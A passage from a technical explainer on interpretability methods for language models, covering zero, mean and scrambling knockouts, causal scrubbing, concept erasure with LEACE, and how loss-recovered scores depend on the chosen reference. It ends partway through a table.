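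The two-value example meets this condition because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and the logit there is a linear function of z. A component in a transformer's last layer nearly meets it too, apart from the rescaling most models apply before computing logits. Earlier components feed into nonlinear layers, so the condition can fail for them. In Pochinkov and colleagues' experiment on RoBERTa, values from random tokens did less damage than mean values, so the loss cannot have been convex in the replaced coordinates.

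### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the best-known argument for scrambling and uses it to test whole explanations of a model's behaviour. The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and assigns each step to a component. The researcher then swaps the activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable and checks whether the loss stays the same.

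Suppose a network reads three numbers and determines whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C plays no part. If so, the researcher can replace A's value on the input (5, 6, 7) with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's value can come from any input.

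The algorithm makes all the permitted replacements in the same run:

1. Draw an input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current step and has a role in the hypothesis, draw a donor on which the corresponding feature has the same value.
3. For the components that feed into the step but have no role, draw a single donor at random.
4. Treat each component from step 2 as the new current step, with its donor as the new input, and repeat until the procedure reaches the model's input.
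5. Run the model with these values, average the loss over many runs, and compare it with the intact loss.

Scrambling one component is the special case in which the hypothesis gives that component no role and leaves the rest of the model alone. The matched donors in step 2 keep the feature that the researcher thinks the component conveys and change everything else, unlike the donors in a counterfactual swap on the indirect-object task. A rise in loss therefore means that the component conveys something the hypothesis left out, either as well as that feature or instead of it.

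Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string opens correctly and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and that a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. They also specified how the heads get this information. They scored the results on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. The part of the hypothesis about the first two heads scored 88% and the part about the third scored 84%, but the two together scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, and the full version mixed values from up to 51 different inputs in one run.

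Their second case was induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern, in a two-layer model. The standard explanation is that an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head uses this mark to find what followed the current token last time. This explanation scored 35% on text where induction is likely to help. The score rose to 86% after they revised the explanation to let the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several more paths for information. A researcher who only removed the induction heads would have seen the loss rise and might have taken that as confirmation of the simple explanation.

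The method allows a swap only when the feature has exactly the same value on both inputs, so it handles continuous quantities badly. It also needs a suitable donor in the dataset, and for a very specific feature there may be none. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which of them a component represents. Redwood Research also warn that a false hypothesis can pass. For example, scrubbing can disable parts of the model that were lowering its performance, and this gain hides the harm from whatever the hypothesis left out. In a later comment on the post, one member of the team said they were confused about how to interpret the method's numbers.

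### The case against fixed values

Redwood's preference for scrambling follows from the claim they want to test. When researchers call a component unimportant, they rarely mean that it could take any value at all. A huge number would wreck the model. Redwood Research formulate a weaker claim, that the behaviour may depend on the values the component usually takes but not on which input produced them. Scrambling preserves the usual values and breaks their link to the input, so it tests that claim directly. They give three reasons why zero and mean knockout do not:

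- Fixed values take the model outside its normal range of activations. Even the mean may be a value the component never takes.
- Fixed values can shift measured performance unpredictably. If a model that estimates a quantity happens to give higher answers when a component is at its mean, mean knockout will hurt on inputs where the model already guesses too high and help where it guesses too low.
- Fixed values remove variation that later layers may rely on, and so they misrepresent what the component does in the intact model.

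A toy case shows how mean knockout can mislead where scrambling does not. Suppose a component's value z is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the input, but later layers respond to its size. The rest of the model finds the right answer, and the logit in favour of that answer is 4|z| − 2. The intact model's loss is 0.127 nats, and scrambling leaves it unchanged because |z| is always 1. Mean knockout replaces z with its mean, 0, which changes the logit from 2 to −2 and raises the loss to 2.127 nats. A researcher relying on mean knockout would wrongly conclude that z carries important information about the input.

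This is a good argument against zero and the mean, but not against every fixed value. Setting z to the constant 1 would also have left the loss at 0.127. Li and Janson introduced optimal knockout, which searches for such constants, two years after Redwood's post. Only the third reason applies to every constant, because even a well-chosen one removes variation.

### Two components with the same information

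The two-copy example isolates that reason. Let s be +1 or −1 equally often. The right answer is A when s = +1 and B when s = −1. Two components, z1 and z2, each equal s. The logit for A is 2·sign(z1 + z2), where the sign of 0 counts as 0, and the logit for B is always 0. In the intact model, z1 + z2 = 2s, so the logit for A is 2s and the loss is 0.127 nats, as before. Each copy has a mean of 0, so zero knockout and mean knockout are the same here.

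| Intervention | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.127 |
| Knock out one copy | 0.127 |
| Scramble one copy | 0.410 |
| Knock out both copies | 0.693 |
| Scramble both copies, each with its own donor | 0.910 |
| Scramble both copies with the same donor | 1.127 |

Knocking out one copy leaves the model's answer correct, because the other copy alone still gives the sum the right sign. Scrambling one copy also leaves the answer correct on the half of the inputs where the donor has the same s. On the other half, the two copies cancel, so the sum is 0 and the model gives each answer 50%. The loss is 0.127 on the first half and 0.693 on the second, for an average of 0.410.

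In Redwood's view, the knockout wrongly suggests that the component doesn't matter. The first copy does encode s, and later layers do read it: changing it to the opposite value makes the model lose its confidence. Its value on this particular input therefore matters, and only scrambling detects that. Redwood describes a similar case in which a model trained with dropout keeps a spare component.

On Li and Janson's account, the extra 0.283 nats are spoofing. They ask how well the model could do without the component, and here it could do exactly as well, since the second copy supplies the same information. Replacing the first copy with any constant between −1 and 1 leaves the loss unchanged. The harm from scrambling comes entirely from a contradiction between the copies that never occurs in the intact model, much like the example of the four-year-old with three children.

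Both readings are correct, because the knockout tests whether the model can do without this copy, while scrambling tests what later layers respond to. The model's performance does not depend on the first copy at all, so the 0.283 nats are not a measure of that dependence. They show that the copy has an influence, and their size depends on how the later layers handle a conflict.

Whether a knockout misses the copy also depends on the later layers. If the logit were z1 + z2, the intact loss would again be 0.127 nats, but knocking out one copy would halve the logit and raise the loss to 0.313. Scrambling it would still give 0.410, so both tests would detect the copy. In the original version, the sign function discards the strength of the combined signal, so removing one copy's value changes nothing, and scrambling has an effect only when the new value opposes the other copy's. A null result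 from a knockout is therefore weakest as evidence that a component doesn't matter when a researcher suspects that several components carry the same information.

### One donor or several

When researchers scramble several components at once, they can take all the values from one donor or draw a new donor for each component. In the two-copy example, a single donor gives a loss of 1.127 nats and separate donors give 0.910. With a single donor, the copies always agree, and the model confidently gives the donor's answer, which is wrong half the time. With separate donors, both copies are right on a quarter of the inputs and wrong on another quarter. On the remaining half they disagree, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 50%.

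The impossible combinations produced by separate donors thus make the loss lower here, because the conflicting values keep the model from being confident. This won't hold in general, since a real network may respond to conflicting values with nonsense rather than less confident predictions. Statisticians have the same worry about shuffling variables.

Using one donor for every component in a group tests whether the group as a whole conveys anything relevant about the input, and leaves the relations between the components intact. Using a separate donor for each component also tests whether those relations matter. A researcher who only wants to know whether the group matters has no reason to test this stronger claim.

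In causal scrubbing, all components that feed into the same step and have no role in the hypothesis share a donor. Redwood Research chose this rule because drawing a separate donor for each component would make the result depend on how the researcher diagrams the model. A diagram can show an attention layer as one component or as twelve heads without changing what the model computes, but separate draws would give the layer one donor in the first case and twelve in the second. The two-copy example has the same ambiguity. A researcher who treats z1 + z2 as a single component can only obtain 1.127, while one who lists the copies separately can obtain 0.910 from the same model. Components that feed into different steps still get different donors, so the rule reduces the dependence on the diagram but doesn't remove it.

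### Comparing swaps with zero knockout

Knockout and scrambling can disagree about how much a component matters. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) measures this disagreement to distinguish components that carry content for the task from those that the computation merely needs in place. Replacing a content-carrying component's output with its output on another prompt should do more damage than removing it, because the model would then use false information. If a component supplies something similar on every prompt, removing it should do more damage than replacing its output.

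Their method, which they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition after a standard way of dividing up the variance of a model's output, works on the attention part and the MLP part of each layer. For each prompt they compute a margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. They then replace the component's output at the last position of the prompt, once with its value from a donor prompt and once with zero. In both cases the score is

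average of (intact margin − new margin)² / (2 × variance of the intact margin)

The average squared difference between the margins of two unrelated prompts is twice the variance of the margin, so a score of 1 means that the intervention changes the margin as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would. Guo and colleagues treat scores above 1 as a sign that the intervention has pushed the model into an abnormal state. An improvement in the margin raises the score as much as an equal deterioration does, so the score is not a loss. Guo and colleagues subtract the zero score from the swap score and interpret a positive difference as evidence of content.

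On 500 prompts about facts, the first MLP in GPT-2-small (layer 0) had a swap score of 0.181 and a zero score of about 0.078, a difference of 0.103. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing this MLP's output with its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the right answer from first place to 95th. Zero knockout ranked the same MLP only ninth of the 24 components. On the indirect-object task, its difference was negative, and late attention layers had the clearest positive differences. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the sign of the difference as depending on both the component and the task.

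The meaning of the sign is less certain. To justify their interpretation, they model the component's output as a constant part plus a part that varies with the prompt, and assume that the margin responds almost linearly to both. Let C be the average squared effect of the varying part on the margin, and N the squared effect of the constant part. Zero knockout removes both parts, so the average squared change is C + N. In a swap, the constant part cancels and the varying part changes by the difference between two draws, so the average squared change is 2C, by the same calculation that gave the √2 above. The difference between the two scores is then proportional to C − N. Its sign shows whether the component's variation has a larger effect than its average. This is narrower than showing whether the component carries content, because a component with a large average output can carry a great deal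 of content and still get a negative sign.

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean knockout to check that the result did not depend on setting the component to zero. The swap score was still higher, by 0.067 for the first MLP and 0.011 for the attention part of layer 9. But in their own model, mean knockout gives an average squared change of C, half that of a swap. The swap score should exceed the mean-knockout score for every component whose variation affects the output, so a positive difference does not confirm the result.

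The first MLP also fits the theory poorly. If the swap gives 2C and zero knockout gives C + N, the swap score can be at most twice the zero score, and the zero score can't be lower than the mean score. The measured swap score was 2.31 times the zero score, and the zero score of 0.078 was below the mean score of 0.103. Sampling error may explain some of this, but in a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ratio for the first MLP was 5.37. More likely, later layers respond nonlinearly, in which case the sign is a less reliable indication of the component's role than the theory implies.

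Matching donors carefully made little difference. Guo and colleagues chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar in margin and in how much each layer contributed to the output, to keep the replacement realistic. With random donors from the same task, the first MLP scored 0.202 instead of 0.181, a difference within the sampling error. Their swap is therefore close to ordinary scrambling in practice.

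They also tested the ranking by pruning. When they kept only the two components with the highest swap scores, the first MLP and the attention part of layer 9, and set the other 22 to zero, GPT-2-small still gave the right answer on 70.0% of the prompts. Keeping the two components with the highest zero-knockout scores instead gave 57.4%. This is evidence against using zero knockout to rank components, but it isn't evidence that swaps are better than knockouts in general, because mean knockout ranked the same two components highest as swaps did.

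Their more convincing experiment controls what the donor has in common with the current prompt, which is impossible when the replacement value is a constant. They took facts with a subject and a relation, such as a person and that person's citizenship, and compared donors that shared the subject with donors that shared the relation.

| Donor shares | Swap score, MLP in layer 0 | Swap score, attention in layer 9 |
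|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| The relation | 0.081 | little changed from 0.067 |

A donor with the same relation removed most of the effect at the first MLP, and a donor with the same subject removed most of it at layer 9. The first MLP therefore mainly conveys the relation at the last position, and the attention at layer 9 mainly conveys the subject. The MLP result may not be very surprising, because the last position has probably taken in little that early in the model beyond the prompt's closing words, such as "owned by", which depend on the relation.

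## Deletion: removing a direction from everywhere it is written

An attention head or MLP layer usually carries several features, so replacing its whole output disturbs all of them. A single feature may also come from several components. In a deletion, the researcher picks a direction u in activation space and removes the activations' projection onto u, regardless of which components contributed to it.

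### Projection and its mean-preserving form

The usual operation is an orthogonal projection:

x' = x − (u·x)u

Because u is a unit vector, u·x' = u·x − u·x = 0, and the part of x orthogonal to u doesn't change. Projection at a single layer and token position is therefore the same arithmetic as a zero knockout of the coordinate along u, and it has the same weakness. If u holds z in the two-value example, the loss is again 3.002 nats, mostly because of spoofing.

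Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, chose a different formula for this reason. They point out that later layers may rely on a direction's nearly constant value as a bias term, which projection would remove. Their version puts the average back:

x' = x + P(x̄ − x)

Here x̄ is the mean activation over a dataset, and P = uuᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along u. The coordinate along u becomes u·x̄ on every input. This is a mean knockout of that coordinate. In the two-value example, the loss is 0.693 nats.

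Belrose and colleagues used the formula to check their tuned lens, a set of learned maps that turn the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's predictions, then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small open language model, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

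### How far a deletion reaches

A projection formula describes what happens to one vector. The researcher must also choose whether to apply it at one layer or all layers, and at one token position or all positions. Belrose and colleagues removed their directions at one layer but at all positions.

After a direction u is deleted at one layer, later layers can write it again. Let F(x) be what the next layer adds to the stream x. The projection leaves a stream x' with no part along u, but the next layer outputs x' + F(x'), whose coordinate along u is u·F(x'), which is zero only if the layer writes nothing along u. The layer may recompute the feature from other directions, or an attention head may copy it from a position where it wasn't deleted. Elazar and colleagues found that after they removed a property from BERT at one layer, they could largely recover it from later layers.

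Suppose that, in the two-value example, layer 3 writes half of the value z along u, and layer 7 writes the other half using information stored elsewhere in the stream.

| Where the researcher deletes u | Loss with plain projection | Loss with the mean restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| After layer 3 only | 1.073 | 0.313 |
| After every layer | 3.002 | 0.693 |

Deleting u after layer 3 alone leaves half the signal, and with the mean restored the model still gets every answer right, though less confidently. So a small loss gap after deleting a direction at one layer may mean only that the model wrote the direction again afterwards.

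A researcher can remove a direction u everywhere by projecting it out of the activations after every write to the stream, or by changing the weights so that no component writes it. Both procedures give the same model. Let Q = I − P be the matrix that removes the part of a vector along u, let x₀ be the embedding at the start of the stream, and let Fₖ be the output of the k-th component that writes to the stream.

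1. Projecting the activations gives x'₀ = Qx₀ and then x'ₖ₊₁ = Q(x'ₖ + Fₖ(x'ₖ)).
2. Since x'ₖ already has no part along u, Qx'ₖ = x'ₖ. The update is therefore x'ₖ₊₁ = x'ₖ + QFₖ(x'ₖ).
3. Each component's last step is to multiply some vector h by an output matrix W and add a bias b, so Fₖ = Wh + b. If the researcher replaces W with QW and b with Qb, the component writes QFₖ instead.
4. If the researcher also multiplies the embeddings by Q, the edited model starts at Qx₀ and follows the update in step 2. Its activations match those of the projected model at every layer, and so does its loss.

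Removing a direction u by editing the weights is equivalent to projecting u out of the residual stream at every position and after every write, provided the edit covers every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including any position embeddings. The model must also normalize only the copy of the stream that each layer reads. BERT normalizes the stream itself, and the learned scaling in that step can add a component along u to a vector that had none.

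Editing the weights in this way has the same effect as plain projection, which sets the value along u to zero. To preserve the mean instead, the researcher also has to add each component's average output along u back as a bias. Weight edits apply to every input and position, so they can't test whether a direction matters at one particular position.

### Deleting a direction and removing a unit

Even within one layer, many units can contribute to the same direction. An MLP's output is the sum of its hidden units' fixed output vectors wⱼ, each multiplied by that unit's activation hⱼ, so the output's coordinate along u is the sum of hⱼ(u·wⱼ) over all units. Removing one unit removes one term of this sum, while deleting u removes the whole sum.

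In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) gave a quarter of each MLP layer's budget in a 125-million-parameter language model to units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two values between 0 and 1. This made some of the units readable. One unit in the first layer separated function words such as "the" from content words such as "Nintendo". But removing that unit's output, or reversing one of its two inputs, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats.

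Oskin then projected the function/content direction out of the first layer's output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal norm did, and the damage was 1.6 times as concentrated at function words. For a second unit, which tracked sentence boundaries, the figures were 228 and 4.2. He explains that training spreads each feature over many units, so no single unit is necessary, and advises researchers to ablate directions instead of units.

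The advice follows from the sum above, but the 148 is harder to interpret. It compares the direction with a random direction, so it doesn't show how many times more the direction matters than the unit. A random direction is also a weak control, because it usually holds little of the activation. Projection also removes the direction's average value, so some of the effect may come from losing a bias rather than information about function words.

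### A concept can outlast its direction

Researchers often use a probe to find a direction for a concept, such as part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that projecting this direction out may leave behind some information about the concept or affect other concepts.

Both problems appear in a two-dimensional example. Let s be the concept and n an unrelated feature, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the activation be (s + n, n). A linear probe can recover s perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives it the direction (1, −1)/√2. Projecting out that direction leaves n + s/2 in both coordinates. A new linear probe can still identify s 75% of the time by guessing +1 when this value is above 1 and −1 otherwise.

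Elazar and colleagues dealt with this by using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its directions, trains another probe on what remains, and stops when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. In the two-dimensional case, the second round would remove everything left, including n. In BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, INLP removed 264 directions to erase 12 coarse parts of speech and 738 to erase 41 types of grammatical dependency. The large fall in word-prediction accuracy they reported for parts of speech came from removing hundreds of directions.

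### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a concept in one step. After erasure, no linear predictor should do better than the best constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the prediction. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the activations have the same mean in every class of the concept.

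One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if we replaced every activation with its class mean. If all the class means are equal, this replacement makes the activations identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor does better than a constant one under cross-entropy loss.

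Many transformations make the class means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. For a concept with two classes, let d be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which we assume has an inverse. The formula then reduces to

x' = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

An ordinary projection measures the activation along u and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE measures it along Σ⁻¹d, to account for correlations between coordinates, and subtracts along d. LEACE also leaves the overall mean unchanged, because it works with x − x̄.

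In the two-dimensional case, LEACE computes s exactly, as the difference between the coordinates, and subtracts it from the first coordinate only:

| Deletion | What remains | Accuracy of the best linear probe for s | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s + n, n) | 100% | 0 |
| The probe's direction | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | 75% | 0.5 |
| The direction between the class means | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
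| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

Mean projection, which projects out the direction between the class means, erases s as completely as LEACE does, but it also removes the copy of n in the first coordinate.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with each method. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

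| Property erased | Directions removed by INLP | Accuracy after INLP | Directions removed by LEACE | Accuracy after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 779 | 8.7% | 41 | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 45 | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 12 | 90.2% |

Most of the damage INLP did to dependency types and fine parts of speech was therefore unnecessary for erasing them from linear probes. Removing the same number of random directions did even more damage in both cases. Mean projection generally gave results between those of the two methods, at 79.5%, 65.4% and 86.9%, and did more damage than LEACE for every property.

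The choice of erasure method can also change where a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, removing 17 dimensions, and accuracy fell most at layer 11. With INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, accuracy fell most at layer 6.

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept, and a transformer's layers are not linear. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for one class and +1 or −1 equally often for the other. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but an MLP can distinguish the classes by the coordinate's absolute value. A model whose loss barely rises after LEACE may therefore still be using the concept nonlinearly.

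He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, add that the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, and that a linear probe may still succeed within subgroups. They erased one attribute from image embeddings while keeping a second, correlated attribute that the embeddings were meant to predict. Attackers could still detect the first attribute among images with the same value of the second, in all four general-purpose vision models tested. They also prove that when two such binary attributes are associated, an embedding that keeps a linear signal for the second cannot hide the first from linear probes both overall and within those groups.

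### Scrubbing every layer

*LEACE* extends the method to a whole network with concept scrubbing, a procedure that works through the layers in order. It fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the layer on the erased activations, and fits the next eraser to the result. This order is needed because erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so later erasers fitted to the intact model would not match those activations.

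*LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from the input to each layer, just after normalization, rather than from what the layers write. The paper measured loss in bits per byte of text (one bit is 0.693 nats) and compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that also erases linear information but ignores correlations between features.

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Scrubbed with LEACE | Scrubbed with SAL | Token frequencies only |
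|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL alone would have overstated how much. LEACE may overstate it too. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. Losing information can't by itself force a model to do worse than that, since the best use of whatever remains is at least as good as ignoring it. Three of the seven models tested did worse after LEACE, Pythia 6.9B by 0.91 bits per byte. At least that much of Pythia's loss must come from later layers poorly processing the altered activations.

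*LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran some in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, then tested them on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects. A pruned version of the model translated 91% of the test sentences correctly. Scrubbing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced this almost to zero, but scrubbing only the phrase boundaries involved in modified indirect objects reduced it much less. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the model handled the new sentences partly by some method other than applying the grammatical rule.

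Kumon and Yanaka also checked what the scrubbing removed. When they erased phrase boundaries in the full model, accuracy at translating individual content words, which needs no syntax, fell only from 90.1% to 88.8%, so most unrelated information survived. After most of the deletions, a linear probe could not label every word correctly in any test sentence. They take this as evidence that non-linear traces of syntax were negligible, but a linear probe can't detect such traces, and it can fail on every sentence while still labelling many words correctly. The near-total collapse after they scrubbed all phrase boundaries is better evidence, because a model with a usable non-linear copy should have kept some of its accuracy.

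## Relative loss and the reference it is measured against

A loss gap in nats is hard to judge without something to compare it with. A rise of 0.03 nats would be a serious failure in a model that adds numbers almost perfectly, and barely noticeable in one that predicts ordinary text. Researchers therefore often express the loss after an intervention relative to another loss. Let L_intact be the intact loss, L the loss after the intervention, and L_ref a reference loss that stands for a model with nothing useful left. Three forms are common:

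- the loss gap: L − L_intact, in nats
- the ratio to the intact loss: L / L_intact
- the fraction of the way to the reference: (L − L_intact) / (L_ref − L_intact)

Many papers report 1 minus the fraction and call it the loss recovered. The loss recovered is 100% for the intact model and 0% at the reference.

In the two-value example, mean knockout has a gap of 0.566 nats, so it divides the probability of the right answer by e^0.566 = 1.76.

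The ratio is harder to interpret, because it depends on loss that has nothing to do with the component. Suppose every answer in the two-value example had a second, unpredictable token that always added 1 nat to the loss. Mean knockout would then raise the total loss from 1.127 to 1.693 nats. The gap would still be 0.566, but the ratio would fall from 5.5 to 1.5. The fraction would stay the same, because the extra nat is in all three losses and cancels out.

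### One knockout, three percentages

A different problem with the fraction is that someone has to choose the reference. The table gives every form for the two-value example, using three possible references.

| Intervention | Loss | Gap | Ratio | Fraction of the way to an uninformed guess (0.693) | to shuffled labels (1.127) | to zero knockout (3.002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean knockout | 0.693 | 0.566 | 5.5 | 100% | 57% | 20% |
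| Scrambling | 1.127 | 1.000 | 8.9 | 177% | 100% | 35% |
| Zero knockout | 3.002 | 2.876 | 23.7 | 508% | 288% | 100% |

The same mean knockout counts as a relative loss of 100%, 57% or 20%, depending on the reference. One paper could report that the component accounts for 20% of the loss and another that it accounts for all of it, even if both describe the same experiment.

Changing the reference never changes how interventions rank on one model and one set of inputs, because the fraction rises linearly with L. Comparisons across models, layers or datasets can be misleading, because each has its own reference.

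An uninformed guess is the best forecast someone could make without seeing the input. Losing information can't by itself push a model's loss above the loss of this guess, so a fraction above 100% is a sign of spoofing, though spoofing can also occur below 100%. With token frequencies as the uninformed guess, the part-of-speech scrubbing in *LEACE* raised LLaMA 7B's loss 47% of the way from its original value to the guess's loss, and Pythia 6.9B's loss 145% of the way.

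The other two references, shuffled labels and zero knockout, describe models that do worse than an uninformed guess. Shuffling the labels pairs each of the model's outputs with the right answer to some other input, so the outputs are as confident as before but unrelated to the answers. In the two-value example, shuffling gives the same loss as scrambling, because the component holds all the model's information about the input. The loss under zero knockout depends on how later layers respond to zero.

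### Percentage of loss recovered

Redwood Research used shuffled labels as the reference when they scored hypotheses by causal scrubbing. Their percentage of loss recovered is

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact) × 100%

where L_scrubbed is the loss after all the swaps that the hypothesis permits. They knew that the shuffled-label loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated uninformed guess, and chose it because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. A researcher with no explanation at all can still propose that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. This hypothesis permits swapping any output for any other, which amounts to shuffling the labels, so the empty explanation scores exactly 0%.

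Redwood Research also warned that the percentage can exceed 100%, if the swaps happen to improve the model, or be negative, if the swaps leave the loss above the shuffled-label loss. They warned that it means little as a fraction, and they treat it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

The shuffled-label loss grows with the model's confidence, so it is not a fixed reference. If we change the factor in the two-value example's logit formula from 2 to 10, the model gives the right answer a probability above 0.9999, and shuffling the labels produces a loss of 5.0 nats. Mean knockout still produces a loss of 0.693 nats. Knockout now raises the loss by 0.693 nats instead of 0.566, but that increase is only 14% of the increase from shuffling the labels, down from 57%.

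Redwood's own transformer for classifying strings of parentheses was extremely confident. Its intact loss was 0.0003 nats, and shuffling the labels raised this to 4.30, because each of the 39% of outputs that no longer matched cost about 11 nats. Only 26% of the strings were balanced. A constant guess of 26% would have a loss of 0.573 nats, and using this as the reference changes the scores drastically:

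| Hypothesis | Loss (nats) | Recovered, from shuffled labels | Recovered, from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks nesting depth | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| The same, except that the first two heads also check how the string opens | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
| The full hypothesis, including how the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

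In the full test, the scrubbed model therefore did much worse than a constant guess, even though it recovered 72% of the loss. A member of the team acknowledged this in a comment on the results and agreed that the original write-up should have included the comparison. The team member still defended the hypothesis, arguing that scrubbing preserves the model's confidence, so every wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to less extreme probabilities would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess.

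This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it implies that the 72% is the wrong measure. That figure mixes any information the scrubbed outputs still carry about the right answer with the loss from overconfidence. A measurement after rescaling would show how much information remains.

### The score for sparse autoencoders

A similar score is standard in research on sparse autoencoders. To check whether an autoencoder's rewritten version of an activation keeps what the model needs, researchers put it in place of the original and measure the loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for these autoencoders, defines the loss recovered as

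(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H* is the cross-entropy loss with the reconstruction, H_orig is the intact loss, and H₀ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. An autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes in an earlier version of the same formula.

An autoencoder can do very badly and still score well on this scale. If it returned z = 3 on every input in the two-value example, it would discard all the information the component carried but still score (3.002 − 0.693)/(3.002 − 0.127), or 80%.

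*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) raised this objection for real language models. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a reconstruction that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score. The paper's 16-million-feature autoencoder scored 98.2%. Suppose a model has an intact loss of 2 nats per token, and zeroing the stream raises it to 12. A reconstruction scoring 98.2% would still have a loss 0.18 nats above the intact model's, which cuts the probability of the right token by about 16% on a typical prediction.

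The paper proposes measuring the gap in terms of the pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss. If loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a rise from 2 to 2.18 nats would be equivalent to training with 18% of the compute. This measure shows when a small loss gap in a strong model corresponds to a large difference in compute. It requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute for that family of models, which most researchers who study a single model don't have.

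*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calculate their scores using the loss with a zeroed residual stream as the reference. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the loss after replacing activations with their mean over a batch. With that reference, the autoencoder that always returns z = 3 would score 0%.

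A distant reference also makes the scores differ less. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists autoencoders that use from about 80 to 1,900 features per input, and their loss-recovered scores all lie between 0.979 and 0.997. On an automated test of how interpretable the features are, the same autoencoders range from 0.648 to 0.844. The loss scores are close together partly because of the scale. A score of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of the distance to the reference and a score of 0.979 leaves 2.1%, so if the reference is the same, the lower-scoring autoencoder causes seven times the loss gap.

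*SAEBench* treats good reconstruction with few features as necessary but not sufficient for a good autoencoder, and adds other tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests, not including loss recovered, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two. At some settings, both gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they had trained.

### When the number below the line is close to zero

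Ratios to the intact loss become unstable when the intact model is nearly perfect. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on tasks with known algorithms, such as adding two binary numbers. Addition requires carrying a 1 from one column to the next, and linear probes could read this carry bit from the residual stream. If a probe computes w·x + b, it is undecided when the result is 0. Naidu and colleagues deleted the carry feature by moving each activation x the shortest distance to a point where the probe is undecided:

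x' = x − w(w·x + b)/‖w‖²

This is a projection along w, except that it sets the coordinate to the probe's threshold instead of zero. They used a separate probe at each position and compared the resulting loss with the loss after deleting a random direction. Dividing by the intact loss instead gives the ratios in the last column.

| Task | Intact loss | Loss after deleting the carry | Gap | Ratio |
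|---|---|---|---|---|
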